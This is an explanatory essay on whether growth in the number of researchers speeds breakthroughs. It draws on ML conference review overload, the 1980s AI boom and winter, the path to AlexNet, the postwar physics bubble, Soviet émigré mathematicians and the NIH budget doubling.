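NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to the conference grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 (24.5%) of the 2025 submissions, according to the forum user root in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (2025). ICML received about 12,100 submissions in 2025. ICLR received about 11,600 for its 2025 meeting and 19,797 for 2026, as root reported in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (2025). Each paper needs at least three reviewers,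 and many of the available reviewers are students new to the field.

Lu and colleagues write that acceptance "increasingly resembles a coin flip". NeurIPS has tested this by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, without telling either committee which ones. In 2014, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about 26% of these papers. When Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%.

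Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would disagree on 37.5% of them. Disagreement of 23% is therefore better than chance, though not by a wide margin. At that rate, about 11.5% of all papers would get in with the first committee but not the second, which is nearly half of the papers the first accepts.

Submissions grew from about 1,700 to about 9,100 between the two experiments, but decisions were no less consistent. This is good evidence that reviewing was already erratic before this growth, and that the fivefold increase didn't make it worse. But submissions have more than doubled since 2021, so the pattern may not have held.

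Consistency is also the wrong test for overload, because if every reviewer prefers papers that resemble famous work, two committees will agree perfectly and still reject the most original submissions. Lu and colleagues' simulation concerns this kind of bias. Several conferences now ask people who submit more papers to review more. In the simulation, five prolific scientists with similar tastes came to do much of the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around what they liked. However, the model assumes that reviewers penalize a mismatch with their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as low quality, so the result mainly shows what would happen if reviewers were that biased.

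### Repeated work and tiny gains

Crowding can also waste effort before a paper reaches a reviewer. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning researchers rarely publish negative results, meaning new methods that fail to beat existing ones. If ten teams have the same unsuccessful idea, each will run its own experiments without learning about the other nine. Nobody knows how often this happens, because few of the failed attempts are published.

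Successful work overlaps as well. Karl and colleagues give the example of GoogLeNet and VGG, two deep image-recognition networks that separate teams developed at the same time. The networks took first and second place in the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. They are an odd example of waste, though, because their designs were quite different, and the success of both gave researchers more reason to believe that deeper networks worked better. The duplication that lowers λ is more likely to be among failed projects.

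Research on pruning is a clearer example of many papers producing little demonstrable progress. Pruning means removing connections from a neural network to make it smaller and faster, ideally without making it less accurate. Davis Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 pruning papers in *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020). More than a quarter didn't compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and about another quarter compared it with only one. The papers also used so many different networks, datasets and measures that the team couldn't work out how much progress the field had made in three decades.

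The field may still have made progress. Pruning did work, and some methods may have been much better than others. But a newcomer in 2020 couldn't have used the literature to pick the best one, and a really good new method would have looked much like the rest.

Gains can be too small to matter even when everyone uses the same test. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. In several of them, the winner's lead was smaller than the random variation in the scores. If a good idea is only slightly better at first, it could be hard to notice among thousands of papers that each claim a slight improvement.

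### When anyone can run the test

A large improvement is much harder to overlook. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), which shares its title with Chu and Evans's paper, finds their theory very plausible but makes an exception for new tools that a small laboratory can easily check for itself, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. A biologist can try CRISPR on her own cells without relying on the leading authority's opinion of it.

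AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and within two years nearly all the leading entrants used deep networks. The Transformer beat the best earlier systems on a standard English-to-German translation test by more than two points, in a field where people wrote papers about gains of half a point, and it took less computation to train. Both papers came out in busy fields, and other researchers noticed them quickly.

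According to Chu and Evans, a paper that eventually joins the most cited 0.1% takes a median of nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year. In a field with 100,000, the predicted time is less than a year. They fitted this trend to papers from 1980, when few if any fields were that large, so the second figure is probably an extrapolation. They interpret the faster rise as a sign that ideas no longer spread gradually, but a paper with an obviously better result would rise just as fast.

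Benchmarks help a new idea only once it scores higher than the alternatives. In 2005, a neural network would usually have lost an image-recognition test to the methods popular at the time, because it lacked the data and computing power that AlexNet later had. Anyone who judged by test scores would have given up on neural networks. Today, a researcher with an idea at that stage has to get it past overworked reviewers and compete with thousands of other submissions, many of which already report slightly better scores.

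## What did earlier AI booms and winters add to the field?

Neural networks were an idea at that stage for most of the time between 1986 and 2012. AI was booming at the start of that period, though most of the money went to expert systems. The boom drew in thousands of people, so it is a good case for asking whether adding people to a field brings the next breakthrough sooner.

### Programs made of rules

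An expert system consisted of a long list of if-then rules and a program that applied them. One of the most successful was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. R1 took a customer's order and worked out which parts were missing and how everything would fit together. To simplify, one rule might be "if the order includes a disk drive but no controller, add a controller", and another "if a controller has no free slot, add a cabinet". R1 compared its rules with the facts about the order, carried out one that matched, and then checked the rules again, because the new controller might need a cabinet. It stopped when no rules applied. Digital estimated that R1 saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

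Expert systems took a lot of work to extend because someone had to write every rule by hand. Engineers interviewed specialists, who often couldn't explain how they reached a decision, and had to revise the rules whenever the facts changed. Elliot Soloway and two colleagues reported in 1987 that the expert system R1 had grown to about 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. A new rule could also interfere with one that somebody else had written years before, and nobody could be sure which rules would affect each other. Very little of this work carried over to a new subject, so a company that wanted a program to diagnose faulty pumps had to start again with a specialist in pumps.

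### Who came to the boom

The records of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which held its first conference in 1980, show how fast the boom grew. In Reddy (2005), *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)*, a former conference chairman recalls about 16 companies sharing one room at the first trade show. Membership rose from 3,000 to 6,100 in the year to August 1984 and reached 8,651 in early 1985 (AAAI, 1985). Researchers submitted about 370 papers to the 1984 conference and 817 to the one in 1986 (AAAI, 2023). By 1988 the conference had 96 exhibitors and 5,588 paying attendees. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, credits expert systems with the rise in attendance, which brought the association a lot of money.

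Most of these people did not do research. In AAAI's 1988 statistics, research scientists made up 14% of attendees, and deans, professors and teachers another 8%. Together they numbered about 1,200, only a little more than the total attendance in the early years, which was under 1,000. The comparison is rough, since some engineers also did research and the early meetings included some non-scientists. But most of the growth seems to have come from managers, programmers, consultants and others who wanted to use AI or sell it. In 1984, about 2,600 people attended the tutorials, and the conference accepted 69 papers.

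Company spending is harder to estimate. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but any such total depends on what counts as AI.

Governments spent heavily too. Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would reason by logic, hold conversations and translate between languages. The project cost about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million, and borrowed most of its researchers from Japanese electronics companies. Partly in response, the US defense research agency DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

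### The warning in 1984

At the AAAI conference in Austin, Texas, in August 1984, a panel discussed whether the AI boom could end in disaster. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reports what the speakers said. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote R1) opened with a worst case for the next five years, though he didn't think it was likely. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't work, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid any mention of AI. Some people were already calling this scenario an "AI winter".

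Roger Schank, also at Yale, was more worried. Large companies such as Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, and he wondered who was in them, since there weren't that many AI researchers. He found that many members had no training in AI beyond reading a book. He expected them to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to the top of the Defense Department. An official from the defense research agency had told him that "we have more money than there are scientific researchers", but Schank didn't think the money could fix the shortage while companies paid product developers so well and research was, in his opinion, the least attractive job on the market.

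If he was right, the boom took able people out of research as well as adding weak recruits. In the earlier example of a field with 100 core researchers, losing able people would reduce the core's output while the headcount doubled.

Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, partly agreed. He said there weren't enough good people, and that scientists were doing engineering work because the new industry had no engineers of its own. But he thought the industry could train its own staff, and he expected a shakeout followed by enough successes to keep the funding going. An audience member made a better case for the newcomers, arguing that companies had taken many of the field's PhDs but had also trained people with master's degrees who could support researchers as laboratory technicians do in other sciences. Schank welcomed this because he thought AI needed an enormous amount of engineering, but he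 worried that these people would start to think of themselves as researchers.

Schank was giving an impression rather than a count. He openly disbelieved in expert systems and had just started a software company. But the panel's defenders of expert systems had little hard evidence. Asked to name successful systems other than R1, John McDermott listed several, but he couldn't say how much companies used most of them or what they saved. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought useful systems were about 10% AI and 90% other things. He also thought AI might be better off if the commercial work split away and left the researchers to their own problems.

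### The collapse

The trouble began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Companies had bought these computers, which were designed for the programming language that most AI researchers used, but cheaper general-purpose workstations could now do the same work. An archived copy of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dates the end of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988. The Fifth Generation project built its parallel machines but never came close to computers that could hold a conversation. Few customers wanted hardware designed around logic when ordinary processors were improving quickly. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

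The association's accounts show which people left. The figures are what each activity earned after its own costs:

| Activity | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | $594,434 | $87,283 |
| Exhibits | $380,086 | $11,093 |
| Main conference | $274,690 | $75,207 |
| Memberships | $319,208 | $306,285 |

Most of the money had come from exhibitors and tutorial students, and by 1992 most of that income was gone. Memberships brought in nearly as much as before, but only after the basic fee had gone up from $25 to $40. AAAI (1993) recorded that exhibit revenue was still plummeting and that membership had been falling for two years. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that in the mid-1990s the euphoria was over and people still feared another winter.

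The worst case that Drew McDermott had described, and thought unlikely, partly came true. Strategic Computing had cut its AI work, Japan had turned to other projects, and many start-ups had failed. But research funding never disappeared, and AI winters are barely visible in long-run data on the field's output.

### What the boom left behind

R1 and other systems did useful work for years, and companies still use programs made of if-then rules to approve loans or check insurance claims. Funding from the boom also supported research on knowledge representation, or how to store facts so that a program can reason with them. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that hospitals use to record diagnoses, relies on methods that grew out of that research. A program that stores the facts that viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia and that pneumonia affects the lungs can find the records of patients with viral pneumonia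 when a doctor searches for lung disease.

Expert systems also gave researchers the problem of how to reason with uncertain knowledge. Specialists are often unsure, so most systems attached rough confidence scores to their rules and combined them in ways that could contradict probability theory. Judea Pearl, who had presented work on game-playing programs at the first AAAI conference, presented a better method there in 1982. He drew each uncertain fact as a point in a network, joined it only to the facts that directly affected it, and showed how to update all the probabilities when new evidence came in. These Bayesian networks became one of the main approaches to machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s, and Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor.

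The vehicle research outlasted Strategic Computing, the DARPA initiative that funded it. DARPA's first vehicle moved only at walking pace in 1985. The initiative also supported a group at Carnegie Mellon that drove a converted van, and in 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student there, began using a small neural network to steer it. His program, ALVINN, learned to set the steering wheel's position from a coarse camera image of the road. Some of the boom's money therefore went to neural networks, although that had not been the plan.

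The case against the boom is that its main work, encoding specialists' rules, had little to do with the breakthroughs of the 2010s. AlexNet contains no such rules. Looking back, Reddy was surprised by how few papers at the 1980 conference were about learning. Mackworth (2005), then president of AAAI, admits in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI* that in AI's early years its researchers attacked and excluded rival approaches, including neural networks and even probability theory.

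The verdict also depends on when someone gives it. In 2005, a historian would probably have picked Bayesian networks, which came from a regular at the field's main conference, as the most important AI idea of the 1980s. The same historian might have treated neural networks as a disappointment.

The exclusion was not complete, however. Geoffrey Hinton joined the association's council in 1988 and taught a tutorial at that year's conference. The surplus from the boom built up an endowment of more than $5 million, and in 1993 the association gave $8,000 to a summer school for students of neural networks. The grant was very small, but it meant that people who had paid to learn about expert systems helped train students in neural networks, which later overtook expert systems.

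### The people who kept working on neural networks

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a short paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. The program measures the error in the network's output, then works backward layer by layer to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, and changes each connection slightly to reduce it. Repeating this for thousands of examples gradually makes the network more accurate. Others had worked out the mathematics earlier, including Paul Werbos in 1974, but the *Nature* paper showed that the middle layers could learn useful features that nobody had specified.

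Neural networks then had a boom of their own. More than a thousand people went to a conference on them in San Diego in 1987, the year of the first NeurIPS. For the first few years after 1986, then, the field was much larger than the tiny, isolated group of popular accounts. The number of people working on neural networks fell in the 1990s, when methods such as support vector machines matched or beat them on many problems, took less effort to get working and had a tidier theory.

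Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who stayed. Accounts of deep learning's origins usually name a handful of laboratories, including those of Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Yann LeCun in New Jersey and later New York, and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. Including students, these laboratories might have had a few dozen people working on deep networks in 2000. That estimate leaves out many others who used small neural networks in engineering, finance and neuroscience.

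Most of them lived on ordinary salaries. Hinton and Bengio were professors. LeCun worked for AT&T, the telephone company, until the early 2000s. Schmidhuber's institute began with a gift from an Italian businessman. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now known as CIFAR, had started a program on AI and robotics in 1983, at the height of the enthusiasm for expert systems. A CIFAR fellowship helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a new program under Hinton on how brains and machines learn to perceive. The program cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what Strategic Computing had spent. The money paid for some research time and for regular meetings where people whose own departments thought neural networks were finished could compare results.

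Core researchers discovered a good deal during the lean years. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which slide the same small pattern detector across an image, so a network that has learned to recognize an edge in one corner can recognize it anywhere. By the end of the 1990s, banks were using his system to read millions of checks a day. Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter introduced long short-term memory in 1997.

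The small core of researchers had the right general idea about deep networks, but for a while they were wrong about how to make them work, and some of their findings turned out not to matter much. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time on unlabeled data before the main training began. This pretraining revived interest in deep networks, and for several years many people thought it was essential, but AlexNet did without it.

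### Game players and crowd workers

LeCun's best-known check-reading network had about 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had a similar basic design but about 60 million parameters. Training a network a thousand times larger took far more computing power and labeled images, neither of which the neural-network researchers had created.

The computing power came from graphics chips. A video game has to compute the color of millions of points on the screen many times a second, using the same arithmetic for each, so companies such as Nvidia built chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split up in the same way. In 2007 Nvidia released software that made its chips much easier to use for other purposes, and within a few years several groups were training networks on them.

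Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Some early tests suggested that such cards were about 50 times as fast as an ordinary processor. At that ratio, the same run would have taken roughly nine months without them, which would have made it hard to try one design after another. Game players had paid for decades of chip development before neural networks became a significant market.

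The pictures came from ImageNet, a project that Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher, began in 2007. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had organized by meaning, and searched the internet for candidate pictures of each. Then it hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Each worker saw a definition and a page of pictures and clicked on those that matched. Several workers checked each picture to catch mistakes. Nearly 49,000 people in 167 countries took part.

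Some researchers doubted that ImageNet was worth building, according to Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020). Jia Deng, who led the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet, remembered people asking why anyone would try thousands of objects when programs couldn't recognize even one properly. In 2010, the leading image-classification contest had 20 categories and 19,737 images, while ImageNet's contest had 1,000 categories and about 1.46 million images, 74 times as many.

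The game players and crowd workers weren't researchers, so no headcount of the field would include them. Someone who forecast progress in 2005 by counting people in neural-network laboratories would have missed the two changes that mattered most.

But these resources were open to everyone, and most researchers didn't see what they made possible. Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and in 2012 only AlexNet's team did. Mainstream groups had the same images for two years and could have bought the same graphics cards, but they lacked people who believed that a very large neural network would work and knew how to train one.

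Leading figures in AI did not foresee AlexNet's breakthrough either. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) covered a symposium in May of that year at which several founders of the field complained about decades of poor progress and called for a return to research driven by curiosity rather than by narrow applications. But AlexNet came out of a narrow application, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

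### Was a small core enough?

Schmidhuber's team won four computer-vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, shortly before AlexNet's victory. Dotan and Milli point out that these wins had far less effect on the field, and suggest that ImageNet's size helps explain why. They also argue that the switch to deep learning wasn't based on a neutral judgment of which method was best, because ImageNet favored neural networks' ability to use huge amounts of data and computing power. That objection was fair in 2012, but it is weaker now that the same approach has taken over speech recognition, translation and much else.

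The earlier contests also suggest that the Toronto group was less essential than the usual story implies. If Hinton and his two students had skipped the 2012 contest, the Swiss team or another group with graphics cards might well have produced a similar result within a year or two. The breakthrough still needed a core of researchers who had kept working on neural networks.

When the rest of the field ignores a small, stubborn group, people mostly remember that group only if it turns out to be right. A funder who concludes that supporting such groups is the best way to get a breakthrough is therefore showing survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by the cases that succeeded.

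When Hinton joined the AAAI council in August 1988, another member at the meeting was Douglas Lenat, who was taking a very different approach to AI. Lenat thought that programs failed because they lacked common sense, so in 1984 he had started a project called Cyc to write it down, fact by fact. One statement his team entered was that people stop buying things after they die. He kept Cyc going through the winter and for more than three decades afterward, with a small, loyal staff and money from companies and the US government. Cyc found some commercial uses but never redirected the field, though in 2000 an outsider would have had trouble telling whether Lenat's approach or Hinton's would succeed.

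Stephen Grossberg developed his own theory of neural networks from the 1970s onward, and it kept a devoted following. In 2005 Jeff Hawkins, who had made a fortune from handheld computers, founded a company to build AI from a theory of the brain's cortex. Both produced interesting work, but none of it had an effect comparable to AlexNet's.

Suppose that 20 small groups keep working on unfashionable ideas through a winter, and that each has an independent 5% chance of being right. There is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Historians will then describe the successful group's persistence and modest budget, but a funder who had picked one of the 20 at random would have had a 95% chance of backing a failure. These numbers are invented, and neural networks had better odds by the late 1990s, since they could already read checks and steer a van. Still, the example supports funding many small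 groups cheaply, as CIFAR could afford to do, though it gives little reason to expect any particular group to succeed.

A larger group might also have produced AlexNet sooner. Its artificial neurons use a very simple function that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. Dotan and Milli note that many people consider the change to this function essential to the revival of deep learning. Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese engineer, had used it in 1969, and anyone with a computer could have tried it in a deep network in 1995. If a thousand people had been working on such networks instead of a few dozen, somebody probably would have. But they would still have had to wait until 2009 for ImageNet, so the extra people might have brought AlexNet forward by only about three years, unless one of them had also thought of paying strangers to label photographs.

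## What followed when physics, mathematics and biomedicine grew fast?

We can only guess what a thousand extra researchers would have found if they had worked on deep networks in 1995, but other sciences have grown that abruptly. American physics expanded enormously after the Second World War, and hundreds of outstanding mathematicians moved to the United States when the Soviet Union collapsed. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of academic biomedical research.

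### The physics bubble

Before the Second World War, the number of physics doctorates American universities awarded each year doubled about every 13 years. Between 1945 and 1951, it doubled every 1.7 years (Kaiser 2012, *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*). By the mid-1950s, universities were producing as many new physicists every two years as they had between 1861 and 1929. The number of universities awarding the degree rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

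Funding also grew, mostly because of the Cold War. The military provided 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, as Kaiser (2020) notes in *Cold War Classroom*. Physicists therefore had new accelerators and reactors as well as new students.

The first surge came largely from returning veterans, whose education the government paid for. Later growth owed a lot to a misleading statistic. In 1955 Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, reported that the Soviet Union seemed to train two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States. He warned that the two countries' degrees were hard to compare, and that many Soviet students had earned theirs by mail, without laboratory work. Newspapers and government officials repeated the ratio but not the warnings. Hans Bethe, one of the country's leading physicists, used it in radio talks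 without knowing where it came from.

The ratio also depended on counting degrees in engineering, agriculture and health while leaving out science and mathematics. When Kaiser dropped agriculture and health from DeWitt's figures and added science and mathematics, the Soviet lead shrank by a factor of ten. In physics, the same tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, physicists and politicians used this supposed "manpower gap" to argue for a large education act. The act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when the United States awarded only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

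Kaiser compares all this to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm pushes up prices and rising prices create more enthusiasm. Economists usually explain such swings with a "cobweb" model instead. A shortage of physicists raises their pay, which attracts students, but the students all graduate years later and cause a glut. However, a National Research Council panel admitted that no model had ever accurately forecast the supply of and demand for scientists.

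Other countries' experience supports Kaiser's emphasis on politics. In the decade after Sputnik, physics doctorates in Britain grew no faster than doctorates in other subjects, and in Canada they grew more slowly. The Soviet Union's growth most resembled America's. But the fastest American growth came before DeWitt's report, so hype can't explain the whole boom.

The crash came when the Defense Department began to doubt that university research was worth the money, the Vietnam War turned many students against military funding, and the government cut spending on defense and education. In 1970, an article in Physics Today observed that the "insatiable demand" for scientists with doctorates had begun to look less plausible. The following year, 1,053 physicists competed for 53 jobs through the profession's job service. The number of physics doctorates awarded each year peaked in 1971 and had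 fallen by 47% by 1980, compared with a fall of 8% across all subjects over the same period.

### Too much physics to read

The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, printed fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, advised subscribers who had run out of shelf space to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away. In 1962 he reported that issues were close to 500 pages, the most the printer could bind. He thought they had long since passed the psychological limit, and that readers now looked only at the few articles in their own narrow field.

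Some senior physicists fought to keep the journal whole because they didn't want physics to break up into specialties. But when subscribers could choose to receive only half of it, just 45% kept both halves. In 1970 the journal split into four and submissions stopped growing.

Training changed too. In 1928, Berkeley expected its doctoral students to have a good general knowledge of all of physics, but soon after the war few departments still expected this. In related work on quantum mechanics courses, Kaiser found that teachers with large classes spent less time on what the theory means and more on calculations, which are easier to grade.

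If readers of a very large field fall back on famous papers, as Chu and Evans argue, then dividing the field into specialties might help discovery, because a specialist can still keep up with a few hundred papers a year. But physicists then risk neglecting questions that don't belong to any specialty or are hard to turn into a calculation.

This may have happened to the work of John Bell, who showed in 1964 how to test whether the links that quantum theory predicts between distant particles have an ordinary explanation. Few physicists took notice at first. John Clauser, who ran the first such test with Stuart Freedman in 1972, struggled to find a permanent academic job and didn't win a Nobel prize for the work until 2022. In his book *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, Kaiser argues that a group of underemployed physicists in 1970s Berkeley helped keep research on the subject going. This suggests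 that a bust can give people time for unfashionable ideas, but it is only one success, so it is open to the same survivorship bias as the story of neural networks.

### What the physicists discovered

American physics flourished during the boom years. Physicists developed the laser, the theory of superconductivity and the quark model, and discovered the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The physicist David Goodstein (1995) calls the 1950s and 1960s a golden age that produced "genuine excellence".

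Some of the credit belongs to people who were physicists before the boom, such as Bethe and other refugees from the Nazi dismissals that Waldinger studied. But newcomers did core-level work too. John Bardeen, who earned his doctorate in 1936, developed the theory of superconductivity with Leon Cooper, who earned his in 1954, and Robert Schrieffer, who was still a student. In 1973, David Gross and two graduate students, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer, worked out why the force between quarks weakens at short distances. All three had trained during the boom or just after its peak.

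We don't know whether these people would have chosen physics anyway. If they would have, the boom mainly paid for their training and equipment. It may also have drawn talent from other work. *Manpower in high energy physics* (Braden, Fregeau and Frye, 1960) describes a concern that the "glamour" of high-energy physics was attracting too many people away from other worthwhile research.

Great discoveries also probably did not multiply as fast as physicists did. In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked physicists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and pick the more important one in each. Discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s did best, and later ones did worse, with a partial recovery in the 1960s. The number of prizes is roughly fixed, so the survey can't measure how many great discoveries there were. But if the number of discoveries of every size had grown tenfold,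 the committee could have been much more selective, and the average winning discovery should have become more important. However, older discoveries have an advantage in such a survey because physicists have had longer to build on them.

The bust also tests whether the core consisted only of people who would have been there anyway. If it did, it should have survived the crash intact, but a later National Academies report found that the previous two decades had left physics with aging academics and "a smaller core of physicists regularly engaged in basic research". Doing basic research regularly is a much lower bar than redirecting a field, so the very best people may have stayed. Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* reports that growth in the research literature also slowed, from about 12% a year to about 3%. Funding fell at the same time as recruitment, however, so we can't say how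 much of the slowdown came from having fewer new physicists.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union is closer to a real experiment, because it brought new people into American mathematics without much new money. For decades, Soviet mathematicians had worked almost entirely apart from their Western colleagues. Censors opened their mail, and they needed special permission to publish abroad. As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians specialized in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one.

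In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran used this difference to measure the effect of the newcomers. They identified 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, where they added about 1% to the 29,392 mathematicians already active. But the new arrivals published an average of 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, compared with about seven for the Americans. These averages somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the American group included people who had stopped publishing, while émigrés were counted only if they had published after 1992. In the fields that Soviet mathematicians had favored most, émigrés soon accounted for about 12% of the papers published in the United States.

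If these colleagues mostly brought useful ideas, Americans in Soviet-style fields should have gained more than other Americans. If they mostly brought competition, those Americans should have lost. For each American, Borjas and Doran calculated how closely the mix of fields in their earlier papers matched the Soviet mix, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. They then estimated

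papers in a year = personal average + year effect + experience effect + θ · overlap (from 1992 on)

A negative θ means that people in overlapping fields fell behind, and the estimate was about −0.13. Someone with complete overlap would have published 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years, about a third of the average output. But hardly anyone overlapped completely. The average thesis adviser had an overlap score of 0.09, which implies a loss of only about 0.2 papers.

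Using a different measure of overlap, Borjas and Doran found that the most exposed quarter of American mathematicians published about 4,000 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, although their earlier records predicted about 5,100. The least exposed quarter published more than predicted, which might mean that American-style fields were growing for unrelated reasons. But people in overlapping fields still fell behind when Borjas and Doran accounted for each field's own ups and downs.

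### Who lost, and what mathematics gained

Young mathematicians suffered most. For those with less than ten years' experience, complete overlap roughly tripled the chance that they would stop publishing at any given point after 1992. The effect on more experienced mathematicians was small or unclear. Those whose university later hired an émigré were also more likely to move, usually to a less productive department.

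Students whose adviser was an émigré later published about 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3% of students had such an adviser, and Borjas and Doran estimate that losses among students of American advisers in Soviet-style fields outweighed the gain.

The most highly cited papers matter more for breakthroughs than the average paper does. The most exposed quarter, by the first measure, wrote almost a fifth fewer papers that reached the top 10% by citations. The estimated fall in top 1% papers was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Exposed Americans who wrote papers with émigrés showed neither a decline nor an increase in highly cited work.

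The total number of papers is the most important figure for judging whether more people produce more mathematics. From 1992 to 1999, the Americans published about 607 fewer papers a year than predicted, while the émigrés in the United States published 371. The combined total was slightly lower than predicted, though chance could explain the difference. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés mainly replaced work that Americans would otherwise have done.

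The long-run evidence for this is weaker. From 1992 to 2008, the combined total was 284 papers a year above the prediction, with a margin of error from about 40 below to 610 above. The émigrés published about 430 papers a year in that period, so the data fit both the idea that they added nothing to the total and the idea that they displaced nobody.

Counting papers may also miss a gain in quality. If journals have a fixed number of pages, total output can't rise much however good the newcomers are, but editors can replace weaker papers with better ones. Citations were about 4% higher than predicted, which is consistent with a gain in quality but well within the margin of error.

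Other researchers have found clearer benefits by studying how ideas spread. In *Immigration and Ideas* (2015), Ina Ganguli compared papers that Russian scientists had written before moving to the United States with similar papers by scientists who had not moved. After the émigrés arrived, Americans cited their old papers more often relative to the others. The papers hadn't changed, so having their authors nearby seems to have helped people discover or understand them. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had asked everyone he could think of in America about a problem that had puzzled him for 20 years, and he finally got help from a Soviet visitor.

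Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis studied the same shock in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016). They found that mathematicians began to work in larger teams, especially in subfields where Soviet work had been strong. They argue that there was suddenly more to know, so people needed partners who knew different parts of it. This shows that mathematicians adapted to the new knowledge, but larger teams don't necessarily make more discoveries.

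These studies don't really contradict Borjas and Doran, because an American could learn a lot from a new Soviet colleague and still lose a job to him. In a later paper, *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran found that Americans tended to move away from the fields the émigrés entered, which suggests that many Americans thought the competition outweighed the new ideas.

The number of jobs barely changed between 1990 and 1994. Full-time faculty with doctorates in the mathematics departments that trained PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and the number in the leading departments fell. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. The study measures what happens when excellent people compete for a nearly fixed number of jobs. It is much weaker evidence of what they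 would have achieved if universities had created posts for them.

### Five years of growth at the NIH

In biomedicine, funding grew before the workforce did. According to a Physics World review of his book, the demographer Michael Teitelbaum traces the field's later troubles to a 1991 report by the physicist Leon Lederman, who wanted the government to keep doubling its spending on science. Congress did double the budget of one agency, the NIH, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003.

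Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the laboratory work in American biomedicine, and research grants pay for most of them, so a bigger budget meant more trainees. Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014) report in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* that by then the country had more than 40,000 biomedical postdoctoral researchers and awarded about 8,000 doctorates a year in the biological sciences. Universities also expanded. They could pay professors from grants and recover part of the cost of new buildings from the government, so hiring looked cheap as long as the budget kept rising. Grant applications rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to about 46,000 in 2006.

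When the growth stopped, success rates fell sharply, partly because each grant commits money for several years. Suppose an agency spends $400 million a year on four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year, so it starts 100 new grants every year and has 400 running. Its budget then grows by 15% a year for five years, to about $805 million. In the fifth year, it can start about 265 new grants. In the sixth year the budget stays flat, and most of it is already committed to grants from the previous three years, so the agency can start only about 169. If 30% of applicants succeeded in the fifth year, only 19% of the same number would succeed in the sixth, even though the agency still had twice its original budget.

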